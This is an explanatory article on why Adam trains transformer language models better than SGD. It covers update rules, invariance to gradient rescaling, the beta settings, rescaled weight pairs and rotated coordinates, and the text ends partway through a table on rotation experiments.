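# Why Adam trains large models better than SGD: sign-based, diagonal and clipped updates

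## SGD, Adam and the difference between them in training

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam are optimizers, algorithms that adjust a neural network's parameters step by step during training. SGD comes from statistics work in the early 1950s. Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced Adam in *Adam* as a general-purpose method that takes little computation and suits problems with many parameters and noisy gradients. Within a few years it had become a default choice in deep learning. On convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s, SGD usually matches or beats Adam. On transformer language models, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, Adam reaches a much lower error than SGD at the batch sizes in common use, and researchers still disagree about why.

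### Loss, gradient and step

A transformer language model takes a stretch of text and gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A token is a word or a piece of one. The loss at one position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and training lowers the average loss over a large body of text. A model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.4. Researchers often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, because it is easier to picture. A loss of 2.3 is a perplexity of about 10, the same uncertainty as an even choice among ten tokens.

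For each parameter, the gradient holds the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. To lower the loss, an optimizer moves the parameters against the gradient. Computing the exact gradient would take a pass over the whole training set for every step, so engineers estimate it from a random sample, called a minibatch. The estimate is noisy, and a larger batch reduces the noise. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (Glentis, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts batches in large language-model runs at 100,000 to 10 million tokens per step.

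The learning rate, written η, sets how far the parameters move for a given gradient. Training is slow if it is too low, and if it is too high the steps overshoot, the loss rises and the run diverges. Most language-model runs raise the learning rate from near zero over the first few percent of steps and then lower it, so a single quoted learning rate is normally the peak.

### The update rules

Write w for the parameters and g for the minibatch gradient at the current step. The simplest form of SGD is

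w ← w − η g

Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running average m of the gradients so far:

m ← β m + (1 − β) g

w ← w − η m

With the usual β = 0.9, the average covers roughly the last ten gradients. It largely cancels slopes that flip sign from one batch to the next and keeps those that persist. Most papers that compare SGD with Adam use "SGD" to mean this version with momentum. Some papers, including *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, leave out the factor (1 − β). That makes m ten times larger at β = 0.9, so a learning rate of 0.05 in their convention is equivalent to 0.5 in the one above. This difference is easy to miss when comparing learning rates across papers.

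RMSprop, which spread through a 2012 online lecture by Geoffrey Hinton, keeps a running average of the squared gradient and divides by its square root:

v ← β2 v + (1 − β2) g²

w ← w − η g / (√v + ε)

Adam does the squaring, the root and the division separately for each parameter, so every parameter has its own scale, unlike in SGD. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

Adam (short for adaptive moment estimation) combines the two ideas. It keeps both averages,

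m ← β1 m + (1 − β1) g

v ← β2 v + (1 − β2) g²

corrects them for having started at zero, where t is the number of the step,

m̂ = m / (1 − β1ᵗ)

v̂ = v / (1 − β2ᵗ)

and then takes the step

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Kingma and Ba suggested η = 0.001, β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Language-model training often uses β2 = 0.95. The bias correction matters early in training. With the suggested values, m is 0.1 g and √v is 0.032 |g| at the first step, so without the correction m/√v would have a magnitude of about 3.2 instead of 1. When Kingma and Ba removed the correction, training with β2 close to 1 became unstable in the first epochs.

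AdamW changes how Adam handles weight decay, the habit of shrinking all weights slightly at each step. The older way was to add a penalty on the squared weights to the loss, which puts an extra term λw into the gradient. For SGD this does the same thing as shrinking the weights directly, once λ takes the learning rate into account. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out that for Adam it does not, because the penalty term also goes through the division by √v̂, and weights with large gradients then decay less than the rest. Their remedy takes the decay out of the gradient:

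w ← (1 − ηλ) w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Decoupling weight decay from the gradient update cut Adam's test error on image datasets by about 15% in relative terms. Weight decay complicates comparisons of the underlying optimizers, so several recent comparisons set it to zero.

Adam stores two extra numbers for every parameter, and SGD stores one. Ranganath puts Adam's extra memory at about 8 gigabytes per billion parameters in 32-bit precision. A version of SGD that matched Adam would therefore save memory, as well as help explain why the two perform differently.

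### Two parameters, two gradients

Take two parameters whose gradients stay at 100 and 0.01 at every step, and set η = 0.001 for both optimizers.

Under SGD, the running average settles at the gradient itself, so the first parameter moves by 0.1 per step and the second by 0.00001, a ratio of 10,000 to 1. Under Adam, m̂ and √v̂ are both 100 for the first parameter and both 0.01 for the second. Each quotient is almost exactly 1, so each parameter moves by about 0.001 per step. Because of ε, the second parameter's step is smaller than the first's by about one part in a million.

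The effective learning rate is the factor by which an optimizer multiplies a parameter's momentum. For SGD it is η everywhere, here 0.001. For Adam it is η / (√v̂ + ε), which comes to 0.00001 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second. In SGD, η converts a slope into a distance, while in Adam η is roughly the distance itself, since the quotient m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) rarely goes far above 1. Kingma and Ba counted this as an advantage, because an engineer often has some idea of how far the weights need to travel and can choose η accordingly.

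If both parameters have to travel about the same distance, no single SGD learning rate suits them. A rate of 0.1 would move the second parameter by 0.001 per step, as Adam does, but would move the first by 10. Equal steps are not inherently better, though. A parameter can have a small gradient because it hardly affects the loss, and then Adam moves it a long way but barely reduces the loss. Real gradients also fluctuate, and when a coordinate's gradient keeps changing sign, m̂ shrinks while √v̂ does not, so Adam's steps get shorter.

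Clipping is a blunter way to deal with large gradients, and it comes in two forms. Norm clipping shrinks the whole gradient when its length exceeds a threshold c:

g ← g · min(1, c / ‖g‖), where ‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + …)

Coordinate clipping caps each entry on its own:

gᵢ ← sign(gᵢ) · min(|gᵢ|, c)

With c = 1, norm clipping turns the pair (100, 0.01) into (1, 0.0001), which keeps the direction and the ratio of 10,000 to 1. Coordinate clipping gives (1, 0.01), which changes the direction and reduces the ratio to 100 to 1. If c is 0.01 or less, coordinate clipping makes the two entries equal in size, so only the gradient's signs remain. Engineers can apply either rule to the gradient, the momentum or the finished update.

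### The gap

Results in the Adam paper already suggested that Adam's advantage over SGD depends on the task. On a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, Kingma and Ba reported only "marginal improvement over SGD with momentum". After a few epochs v̂ had fallen so low that ε dominated the denominator. When the denominator is the same for every parameter, Adam becomes SGD with momentum at a learning rate of η/ε, so one would expect a small difference. They also trained a linear classifier on movie reviews, representing each review by which of 10,000 words it contained, so most entries were zero. On this task AdaGrad, an older method that divides by the root of the sum of all past squared gradients, beat SGD by a large margin, and Adam did about as well as AdaGrad.

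The split has widened since. In 2017 Loshchilov and Hutter wrote that the best results on popular image datasets came from SGD with momentum. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional image model, for one pass over a large image set, and SGD finished with a loss about 13% below Adam's. Adam did better on a 7-billion-parameter language model that Glentis and colleagues trained, where ordinary SGD ended with a validation loss more than 50% above Adam's. The optimization researcher Frederik Kunstner says in his lecture slides *Adam, Gradient Descent and Zipf's law* that Adam is often a small improvement, but that language models need it.

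The Adam-SGD gap is the difference in final loss between the best run of each optimizer under the same budget. Zhang and colleagues write it as

Δ = L(best Adam run) − L(best SGD run)

where "best" means the lowest final loss over a grid of learning rates and momentum values. A negative Δ puts Adam ahead. Papers often divide Δ by Adam's loss to get a percentage, which needs some care. A difference of 0.1 in loss always means a difference of about 10% in perplexity, yet it is 5% of a loss of 2 and only 2% of a loss of 5.

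The gap has no single size, because it depends on choices that the definition leaves open, most obviously tuning. The "best run" is only the best that somebody tried, and SGD's best learning rate can lie far outside the range that works for Adam. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) compared SGD with AdamW on models that mix attention with state-space layers (a recurrent alternative to attention). After 2,000 steps on Wikipedia text, SGD's loss was between 7 and 9, against 4.1 to 4.4 for AdamW. In a longer experiment of 20,000 steps, with SGD learning rates up to 100, SGD reached 5.12 on one of the models, against 3.52 for AdamW. That SGD result came from the highest learning rate in the grid, so a higher rate might have done better, but raising it further lowered the loss only to 5.07 before training diverged. A better grid would not have closed the gap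 in this case, but the 2,000-step runs alone would have made it look much larger than it was.

Momentum also needs tuning. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier comparisons often left SGD's β at 0.9, although later work suggests much higher values for language models. Their own comparison puts Adam at somewhat of a disadvantage at batch sizes close to one, because they set β1 = β2 to keep the two searches comparable.

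Clipping can change the result more than any of this. Glentis and colleagues reduced their gap from more than 50% to about 2.3% with two kinds of clipping and far higher learning rates. Zhang and colleagues routinely clip the gradient norm for both optimizers, and on a small language model they find SGD only about 8% behind. The two papers also use different models and batch sizes, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of clipping. But because clipping varies, "SGD" may refer to rather different algorithms in different papers.

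The gap between SGD and Adam depends on both batch size and token budget. If the number of training tokens is fixed, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps. Small batches favour SGD, and in most of the settings that Zhang and colleagues tried, Adam overtook it as the batch grew. Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that the ranking of two optimizers can change during a run because the learning rate falls, so a comparison at an intermediate checkpoint may give the wrong winner.

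AdamW was still the dominant optimizer for large language models when Ranganath surveyed the field in May 2026. Some of the largest recent runs instead use Muon, which rescales each weight matrix as a whole. *Kimi K2* (2025) used it to train on 15.5 trillion tokens, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses it but keeps AdamW for the embeddings, the output layer and the normalization weights.

Five explanations for the gap recur in the literature:

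- Gradient noise: minibatch gradients from text contain occasional extreme values, which throw SGD off course and which Adam's division dampens.
- Step size: language-model gradients are so small relative to the weights that training needs very large effective learning rates, and SGD diverges before it can reach them.
- Rare words: most words in a vocabulary seldom occur, so the parameters tied to them have tiny average gradients, and SGD learns them far more slowly than Adam does.
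- Unequal curvature: the loss bends much more sharply along some parameters and in some layers than in others, and SGD's single learning rate has to be low enough for the sharpest of them.
- Batch size: Adam gains more than SGD from the cleaner gradients of a large batch, so the gap comes largely from training with large batches.

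## Which rescalings of the gradient each optimizer ignores

If one parameter has a steady gradient of 100 and another has 0.01, Adam moves both by almost the same distance per step. Multiplying either gradient by a positive constant hardly changes Adam's steps, but it changes SGD's in proportion. An optimizer is invariant to a transformation of the gradient if the transformation doesn't change its updates. Invariance helps narrow down the causes of the Adam-SGD gap. If some feature of language-model gradients amounts to a rescaling that Adam is invariant to and SGD is not, that feature can slow SGD down without affecting Adam.

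### Four ways to rescale a gradient

Write gₜ for the minibatch gradient at step t. The transformations that matter here apply from the first step of training to the last:

- Constant factor for the whole gradient: gₜ becomes c gₜ, with the same c > 0 at every step. Multiplying the loss by 10 does this.
- Changing factor for the whole gradient: gₜ becomes cₜ gₜ, with a new cₜ > 0 at each step.
- Constant factor per coordinate: gₜ becomes D gₜ, where D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. Each parameter has its own multiplier, which never changes.
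- Changing factor per coordinate: gₜ becomes Dₜ gₜ, so each parameter has its own multiplier and all of them may change at every step.

The list runs roughly from weakest to strongest. A changing factor per coordinate includes everything above it, but neither a changing factor for the whole gradient nor a constant factor per coordinate includes the other.

Engineers encounter the first two rescalings when they train in 16-bit precision. Very small gradients round to zero in this format, so engineers multiply the loss by a large number, which enlarges every gradient equally, and the optimizer then divides the gradients by the same number. Blake, Orr and Luschi (2023), in *Unit Scaling*, used multipliers between 128 and 32,768 for their baseline runs of BERT, an early transformer language model. Without the division, SGD would take steps up to 32,768 times too long, while Adam with ε = 0 would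 follow the same path as before. Some software adjusts the multiplier during training, in which case omitting the division would disturb Adam too.

Scaling the whole gradient by a constant c can't explain a gap between well-tuned runs. SGD with learning rate η/c on the scaled gradient takes the same steps as SGD with η on the original, so a learning-rate search corrects for c. A single learning rate can't correct for factors that differ between coordinates. A word's rarity acts roughly as such a factor on the gradients of the parameters tied to it.

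### Why Adam is invariant to a constant factor per coordinate

Set ε = 0 and multiply the gradient by D at every step. Adam's m̂ is a weighted sum of past gradients and v̂ is a weighted sum of their squares, so

m̂ → D m̂ and v̂ → D² v̂

m̂ / √v̂ → D m̂ / (D √v̂) = m̂ / √v̂

Adam's update is the same with or without the rescaling by D, so the weights after the step are the same too. The next gradient before rescaling is therefore also the same, and the argument repeats until the end of training. The entries of D have to be positive because √D² is the absolute value of D, and a negative factor would reverse the step. Kingma and Ba noted this property when they introduced Adam. Blake and colleagues use it to show that multiplying each parameter's gradient by its own constant inside the network, for numerical convenience, doesn't change how the network trains under Adam.

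The same proof covers RMSprop, which has the same denominator. It also covers Signum and Lion, which keep only signs, because multiplying a quantity by a positive constant does not change its sign. Signum moves each parameter by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of its momentum, and Lion takes the sign of a mix of momentum and the current gradient.

All four optimizers lose the invariance when the factor changes from step to step, because Dₜ can no longer be factored out of the sum. Suppose Signum has β = 0.9, the momentum of some parameter is −1 and the new gradient is 5. The new momentum is −0.9 + 0.5 = −0.4. Doubling only the new gradient makes the momentum −0.9 + 1.0 = 0.1, so the parameter moves in the opposite direction. Sign descent without momentum uses only the sign of the current gradient, so it is invariant to every transformation on the list.

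The table below sets ε to zero and assumes that normalization and clipping act on the gradient before any averaging.

| Optimizer | Constant factor, whole gradient | Changing factor, whole gradient | Constant factor per coordinate | Changing factor per coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | no | no | no | no |
| Normalized SGD | yes | yes | no | no |
| SGD with norm clipping | while above threshold | while above threshold | no | no |
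| SGD with coordinate clipping | while all coordinates are above threshold | while all coordinates are above threshold | while all coordinates are above threshold | while all coordinates are above threshold |
| Sign descent | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Signum | yes | no | yes | no |
| Lion | yes | no | yes | no |
| RMSprop | yes | no | yes | no |
| Adam | yes | no | yes | no |

Normalized SGD divides the gradient by its length, g / ‖g‖, which removes any common factor but keeps the ratios between coordinates. *Preconditioned Norms* (Veprikov, Bolatov and colleagues, 2025) describes normalized SGD and sign descent as the same method under two measures of distance. Each takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given step size, but normalized SGD measures that size by Euclidean length and sign descent by the largest coordinate. If normalized SGD normalized after averaging, it would lose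 its invariance to a factor that changes between steps, for the same reason as Signum.

Clipping ignores a rescaling only if the gradient exceeds the threshold both before and after it. With a threshold of 1, norm clipping gives the same result for (1000, 0.1) as for (100, 0.01). Dividing (100, 0.01) by 1,000 reduces its norm to 0.1, so clipping leaves it unchanged and the method is plain SGD. Coordinate clipping gives different results for the original two pairs, (1, 0.1) and (1, 0.01), because it clips only the large entries. It has all four invariances only when every coordinate exceeds the threshold, and it is then sign descent with a step of η times the threshold. Real gradients have many coordinates close to zero, so coordinate clipping usually works as sign descent on some parameters and SGD on the rest.

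The table covers rescaling the gradient while leaving the weights unchanged. Rescaling the weights also changes how far each weight has to move, and AdamW trained worse when Veprikov and colleagues rescaled the input features of a small network. Researchers use "scale invariance" for invariance to either kind of rescaling, and sometimes for invariance to rescaling only the current gradient while the optimizer's stored state stays fixed.

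### What ε does to tiny gradients

Real implementations keep ε above zero. For a parameter with a steady gradient g, Adam's step is

η |g| / (|g| + ε)

With the usual ε = 10⁻⁸, Adam's step is 0.99 η at a gradient of 10⁻⁶, 0.5 η at 10⁻⁸ and about 0.01 η at 10⁻¹⁰. For smaller gradients, the step is nearly proportional to the gradient and Adam behaves like SGD, as it did on CIFAR-10 in Kingma and Ba's experiment.

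Multiplying the gradient by c has the same effect as dividing ε by c:

c m̂ / (c √v̂ + ε) = m̂ / (√v̂ + ε/c)

Practical Adam is therefore invariant only for parameters whose gradients are large compared with ε, so the invariance can hold for some of a model's parameters and fail for others. It fails first for the parameters with the smallest gradients. Without ε, scaling down the gradients by a constant factor per coordinate would not slow the updates to those parameters.

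### Weight decay: AdamW keeps the invariance, Adam with an L2 penalty loses it

AdamW's weight decay term doesn't contain the gradient, so the same proof holds. The proof fails for the older L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss. With this penalty, the optimizer receives g + λw, where g is the gradient of the original loss. Multiplying g by D changes this to D g + λw rather than D(g + λw).

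With a constant factor for the whole gradient, one can work out what goes wrong. Multiplying the loss by 100 gives

100 g + λw = 100 (g + (λ/100) w)

If the loss is multiplied by 100 but the penalty is not, Adam with ε = 0 trains as if the loss were unchanged and the penalty were 100 times weaker. Raising the penalty coefficient λ a hundredfold restores the old behaviour. If each coordinate i of the loss gradient is instead multiplied by a different factor dᵢ, the effective penalty coefficient on parameter i becomes λ/dᵢ, and no single λ restores the old behaviour.

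Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AdamW through Proximal Methods and Scale-Freeness*, call an optimizer scale-free if multiplying each gradient coordinate by its own constant factor doesn't change the updates. To test how much of this property remains when ε = 10⁻⁸, they trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 using AdamW and Adam with an L2 penalty. They multiplied the loss by 10 and by 100, and searched a grid of learning rates and weight-decay values each time. They removed batch normalization, a layer that standardizes each feature over the minibatch, because with it the best weight decay in their experiments was zero, which makes the two optimizers identical. AdamW's test errors across the grid were almost the same at every loss scale, and its best learning rate and weight decay didn't change. For Adam with the L2 penalty, the best values were completely different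 at each scale.

The AdamW result is a weaker check than it looks, because multiplying the loss by 10 or 100 is equivalent to training on the original loss with ε = 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻¹⁰. The experiment therefore confirms that 10⁻⁸ was already negligible for this network. Dividing the loss by 100 would have been a harder test, because it would have raised the effective ε to 10⁻⁶.

Zhuang and colleagues also make a case that scale-freeness helps training. Take a loss that is a sum of separate parabolas, one per parameter:

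f(w) = ½ Σ hᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

The gradient with respect to parameter i is hᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*), so the curvature hᵢ only scales that coordinate's gradient by a constant. A scale-free optimizer therefore takes the same path whether the curvatures all equal 1 or range from 1 to 100,000. In one demonstration, AdamW's path was identical in the two cases, while gradient descent was much slower in the second, even with a tuned learning rate.

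Their theorem extends this to any two functions that share a stationary point (a point where the gradient is zero) and for which the Hessian of one, the matrix of second derivatives, equals the Hessian of the other with each row multiplied by its own positive constant. This condition is restrictive because a Hessian must be symmetric, and multiplying two rows by different constants breaks the symmetry if the corresponding parameters interact. Scale-freeness thus automatically removes differences in curvature between parameters that don't interact, but the theorem is of little use when parameters interact, as they do throughout a neural network.

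The evidence from real networks is correlational. Without batch normalization, gradient sizes differ greatly between the early and late layers of a deep network, and AdamW's lead over Adam with the L2 penalty grew as the networks got deeper. Near the end of training, AdamW's updates were also concentrated in a narrower range of sizes. SGD with momentum diverged on the 110-layer network even at a learning rate of 10⁻¹⁰. Zhuang and colleagues say they did not rule out other causes. The networks were image classifiers without normalization layers, which transformers have, so the SGD result is unlikely to be nearly as strong for transformers.

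### Gradients whose scale drifts

Gradients grow and shrink over a training run, but the invariance listed for Adam in the table covers only a constant factor. How badly it fails when the factor changes depends on how fast the scale changes relative to the number of steps that Adam's two averages cover. An average with β = 0.95 covers about 20 steps and one with β = 0.999 about 1,000, while the usual momentum average covers about 10.

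Suppose a parameter's gradient keeps its sign and grows by 1% per step. Both averages lag behind the current gradient, and after a while each settles at a fixed fraction of it:

m / g = (1 − β1) / (1 − β1/1.01)

√v / g = √[ (1 − β2) / (1 − β2/1.01²) ]

With β1 = 0.9, the first fraction is 0.918. With β2 = 0.999, the second is only 0.220, because the denominator still reflects the small gradients of several hundred steps ago. Adam's step is therefore 0.918 / 0.220 ≈ 4.2 times its base size η. With β2 = 0.95 the step is 1.08η, and with β2 = 0.9 it is 1.00η.

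The next table adds the step after only 100 steps of drift, starting from a constant gradient. It also gives the same calculation for a gradient that shrinks by 1% per step. The base size is 1 for every method.

| Method | Growing 1% per step, after 100 steps | Growing 1% per step, eventually | Shrinking 1% per step, after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, β = 0.9 | 2.48 | no limit | 0.40 |
| Adam, β = (0.9, 0.999) | 2.25 | 4.18 | 0.41 |
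| Adam, β = (0.9, 0.95) | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.87 |
| Adam, β = (0.9, 0.9) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Sign descent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Over 100 steps, Adam's update with the original default of β2 = 0.999 grows with the gradient almost as much as SGD's does. Adam's denominator barely changes in that time, so Adam works like SGD with a fixed learning rate for each parameter. The update takes about 300 steps to get near 4.2 times its base size, and by then the gradient has grown twentyfold. Setting β2 to 0.95 removes most of this sensitivity.

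Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues (2026), in *Why Adam Works Better with β1 = β2*, turn this into a general argument for equal betas. They wanted to explain earlier experiments in which Adam trained at least as well with β1 = β2 as with other settings. They replace Adam's discrete steps with a continuous process in which the two averages have memories of τ1 and τ2 steps, and write δ for the gradient's relative growth per step. When δ is small, the size of the update relative to η is approximately

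1 + (τ2 − τ1) δ

and its direction is the sign of the gradient. The momentum lags by τ1 steps and the denominator by τ2 steps, and if the lags are equal they cancel. The authors conclude that Adam is scale invariant "to first order" if and only if β1 = β2, meaning that the remaining error depends on δ² and on how fast δ itself changes.

The formula works well for the usual language-model setting, β = (0.9, 0.95). With 1% growth per step it gives about 1.10, close to the exact 1.08. For β = (0.9, 0.999) it gives about 10.9, but the exact value is 4.2. The formula assumes small drift, and a gradient that grows by 1% per step changes greatly over a memory of 1,000 steps.

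The same cancellation occurs without the continuous approximation. If we hold Adam's stored moving averages fixed after a long run of constant gradients and multiply only the current gradient by a factor close to 1, the relative change in the step is (β2 − β1) times the relative change in the gradient, which is zero for equal betas. But if one gradient is ten times its usual size, the step grows to 1.81 times its base size with β = (0.9, 0.999) and shrinks to 0.58 times its base size with β = (0.9, 0.9). Equal betas therefore keep slow drift in the gradient's scale from changing Adam's step size, but they don't make Adam invariant to rescaling as sign descent is.

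Fernández-Hernández and colleagues trained six pairs of network and dataset, two of them with small GPT-style language models. They tried every combination of β1 and β2 from 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, with three random seeds except on one of the language datasets, where they ran one. They measured how much the length of the update m/√v fluctuated from step to step, after smoothing over 200 steps. For a given β1, the fluctuation was smallest when β2 equaled β1 in every case for four of the six pairs, and in 78% and 75% of cases for the other two, compared with one third expected by chance. On the language model trained on Wikipedia text with β1 = 0.9, the fluctuation was 0.63 with β2 = 0.9, 1.06 with 0.99 and 1.15 with 0.999.

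The pattern depends on which beta is fixed. On both language models, when β2 is fixed at 0.9 or 0.99 and β1 varies, the smoothest updates come from a β1 larger than β2. A longer momentum average itself smooths the update, and on these models that outweighed the effect of mismatched betas. The grid also leaves out 0.95, the value language-model engineers most often choose for β2, so the experiment doesn't show whether moving from (0.9, 0.95) to equal betas makes a noticeable difference. The drift calculation suggests the difference would be small.

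Some of the advantage of equal betas in this experiment probably has little to do with drift. When β1 = β2, both averages give the same weight to each past gradient, and the size of a weighted mean can't exceed the root of the weighted mean square. So |m̂| ≤ √v̂, and no parameter moves by more than η in one step. The limit is about 7.3 η with β = (0.9, 0.999) and about 1.2 η with (0.9, 0.95). If β1² is at least as large as β2, there is no limit, because after the gradients collapse the denominator decays faster than the momentum and the quotient grows without bound. Every setting in the grid with β1 > β2 meets that condition. On EfficientNet-B0, an image model, the fluctuation was 0.08 with both betas at 0.9 and about 4.9 million with β1 = 0.999 and β2 = 0.9.

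The theory assumes that the gradient varies smoothly, never changes sign and stays away from zero, and that ε is negligible. Minibatch gradients of a language model often change sign from one step to the next, so the theorem describes their slow trend but little of the noise. Fernández-Hernández and colleagues acknowledge that ε shortens the step even when the gradient is constant, and that setting the betas equal doesn't prevent this. They measured how smooth the updates are. Smoother updates may well help a model reach a lower loss, but this experiment doesn't test that.

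## Rescaled weights and rotated coordinates

Adam is invariant to multiplying each coordinate of the gradient by a constant factor. But rescaling a model's weights in a way that leaves its predictions unchanged still changes the paths of both Adam and SGD.

### Twin models with the same predictions

Attention layers make such a rescaling easy. An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by a query matrix and, separately, by a key matrix, and the dot product of one token's query with another token's key sets how much the first token draws on the second. The model's predictions depend on these two matrices only through their product, so doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves every prediction unchanged. Kim (2026) proved in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* that the two models can still train differently under every standard optimizer. Other pairs of matrices in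 a transformer, including attention's value and output matrices, can be rescaled in the same way.

If a model uses two matrices A and B only through their product, multiplying A by c and dividing B by c leaves its function unchanged, but A's gradient becomes c times smaller and B's c times larger. For the rescaled model to still match the original after an update, A's update must be c times larger than before and B's c times smaller. SGD's updates are proportional to the gradient, so A's shrinks and B's grows when the reverse is needed. Adam cancels the factor of c in the gradient and makes the same updates as before, which is closer but still wrong.

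Kim's smallest example has two parameters, a and b, and the loss (ab)²/2. The gradient is ab² for a and a²b for b. Start one run at (1, 1) and its twin at (c, 1/c), so that both have a product of 1 and a loss of 0.5. Adam's first step moves every parameter by exactly η, and the products become

(1 − η)(1 − η) = 1 − 2η + η²

(c − η)(1/c − η) = 1 − η(c + 1/c) + η²

They differ by η(c + 1/c − 2). The same calculation for SGD without momentum gives η(c² + 1/c² − 2).

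| c | Difference after one Adam step | Difference after one SGD step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 η | 2.25 η |
| 10 | 8.1 η | 98 η |
| 100 | 98 η | 9,998 η |

SGD has the same mismatch at a scale factor of c as Adam has at c², but Adam's mismatch can still greatly increase the loss. With η = 0.01 and c = 1,000, one Adam step moves b from 0.001 to −0.009, which changes the product to −9 and raises the loss from 0.5 to 40.5.

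### Why no standard optimizer keeps the twins together

Kim's theorem covers any optimizer that computes a matrix's update from that matrix's own gradients, with or without weight decay, and uses the same learning rate for both twins. Write Ψ(x) for the update computed from a history of gradients x. The twins stay equivalent only if

Ψ(x/c) = c Ψ(x)

for every c > 0 and every history, so gradients c times smaller must produce an update c times larger. SGD gives Ψ(x)/c instead. Adam with ε = 0, sign descent and Lion give Ψ(x). Neither can equal cΨ(x) unless the update is zero.

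Adam with a positive ε needs a slightly different argument. We can rewrite the condition as Ψ(x) = Ψ(x/c)/c and let c grow. Adam's update stays bounded as the gradients x/c shrink towards zero, so the right-hand side goes to zero. Ψ(x) would then have to be zero for every history, so the optimizer would never move.

Two kinds of update rule can still satisfy the theorem's condition. One divides the gradient by its squared length, but its steps grow without limit as the gradient vanishes. The other uses both matrices of a pair. AdamW would also keep the twins equivalent if an engineer adjusted its settings for each coordinate whose weight had grown by a factor s. The engineer would need to know s, multiply the learning rate by it, and divide ε and the weight-decay coefficient by it.

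Training depends on how far each matrix moves relative to its own size. Under SGD, the rescaling divides A's relative update by c² and multiplies B's by c², so the ratio between them changes by a factor of c⁴. Under Adam (with ε = 0) and Lion, each relative update changes by a factor of only c, and the ratio by c². For c = 10, the ratio changes by a factor of 10,000 under SGD and 100 under Adam and Lion, so Adam and Lion halve the mismatch on a log scale. Paired matrices that drift out of balance should therefore hurt SGD more than Adam.

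### What an imposed imbalance costs

To measure the damage, Kim took language models and multiplied one matrix of each pair in layer ℓ by e^(0.2ℓ), then divided the other by the same number. This factor reaches about 100 in the last layer of a 24-layer model. Rebalancing corrects the mismatch by periodically rescaling each pair so that both matrices have the same overall size. Neither change affects the model's predictions.

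In one experiment, Kim trained a model with 123.8 million parameters for 10,000 steps, discarded AdamW's stored averages, and continued from copies of the checkpoint for another 5,000 steps. The edit changed the validation loss at the restart by less than 0.0001. The final perplexities, averaged over seven seeds, were:

| Continuation | Final perplexity |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 20.84 |
| Edited | 24.62 |
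| Edited, then rebalanced every 50 steps | 20.85 |

The edited model ended 0.17 higher in loss, and rebalancing recovered almost all of that. Lion did worse after an edit at the start of training. On a 101-million-parameter model, its perplexity rose from 24.15 to 58.32, and rebalancing brought it back to 23.86. The increase varied widely across the seven seeds (standard deviation 25 points), but rebalancing helped on every seed.

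Kim imposed the imbalance in all of these runs, and rebalancing made little difference without the edit. The unedited 101-million-parameter model trained with AdamW reached 22.88 without rebalancing and 22.91 with it, and the unedited Lion runs also showed no clear difference. Ordinary training does produce some imbalance. In the deep layers of Pythia 410M, a public language model, the sizes of the query and key matrices came to differ by a factor of up to about 6. The edit raised that ratio to roughly 10,000 in the last layer of the 24-layer model.

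By the formulas above, a sixfold difference in size shifts the ratio of relative updates by a factor of 6 under Adam and 36 under SGD. This could contribute to the Adam-SGD gap, but Kim's comparisons used AdamW and Lion, so they don't show how much SGD would lose.

### Rotating the parameter space

Rescaling gives each parameter its own multiplier, whereas a rotation mixes parameters together. Let R be a rotation matrix, which keeps all lengths and angles the same, so RᵀR is the identity. Rotating the parameter space replaces the loss f(w) by

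f_R(w) = f(Rᵀw)

Rotating the coordinates by a matrix R turns the valleys of the loss relative to the axes without changing their steepness. An optimizer is rotation-equivariant if, when it starts from Rw on the rotated loss instead of w on the original, it follows the original path multiplied by R. Its loss is then the same at every step.

SGD is rotation-equivariant. The gradient of f_R at Rw is Rg, where g is the original gradient at w, so the step is

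Rw − ηRg = R(w − ηg)

Momentum is a weighted sum of gradients, so it rotates with them. Adam's update generally does not, because Adam squares each coordinate separately, and squaring a vector's entries before a rotation mixes them gives a different result from squaring them afterwards. The exceptions are transformations that only reorder coordinates or flip their signs.

With the earlier gradients of 100 and 0.01, Adam's first step moves both parameters by η. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees turns the gradient into about (70.70, 70.72), because the 100 dominates both rotated coordinates. Adam again moves each coordinate by η, but in the original coordinates this step moves the first parameter by 1.41η and leaves the second unchanged.

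### Transformers trained in rotated coordinates

Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, tested this on real networks. At each step they rotated the gradient, passed it to AdamW, and rotated the resulting update back before applying it to the weights. A full rotation matrix for 124 million parameters would be too large to fit in memory, so they shuffled the parameters at random and rotated them in blocks of 768. As a check, they trained GPT-2 with SGD in the same way, and the rotation made no difference to its loss.

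They varied how widely each rotation mixed the parameters. The results for AdamW on GPT-2, an early language model, were:

| Parameters that the rotation mixes | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| All of them | 16% slower |
| Those within one layer | slower, but by less |
| Those leaving the same input neuron | slower, but by less again |
| Those entering the same output neuron | no harm, slightly better |
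| Rows and columns of each matrix, aligned with the gradient | faster |

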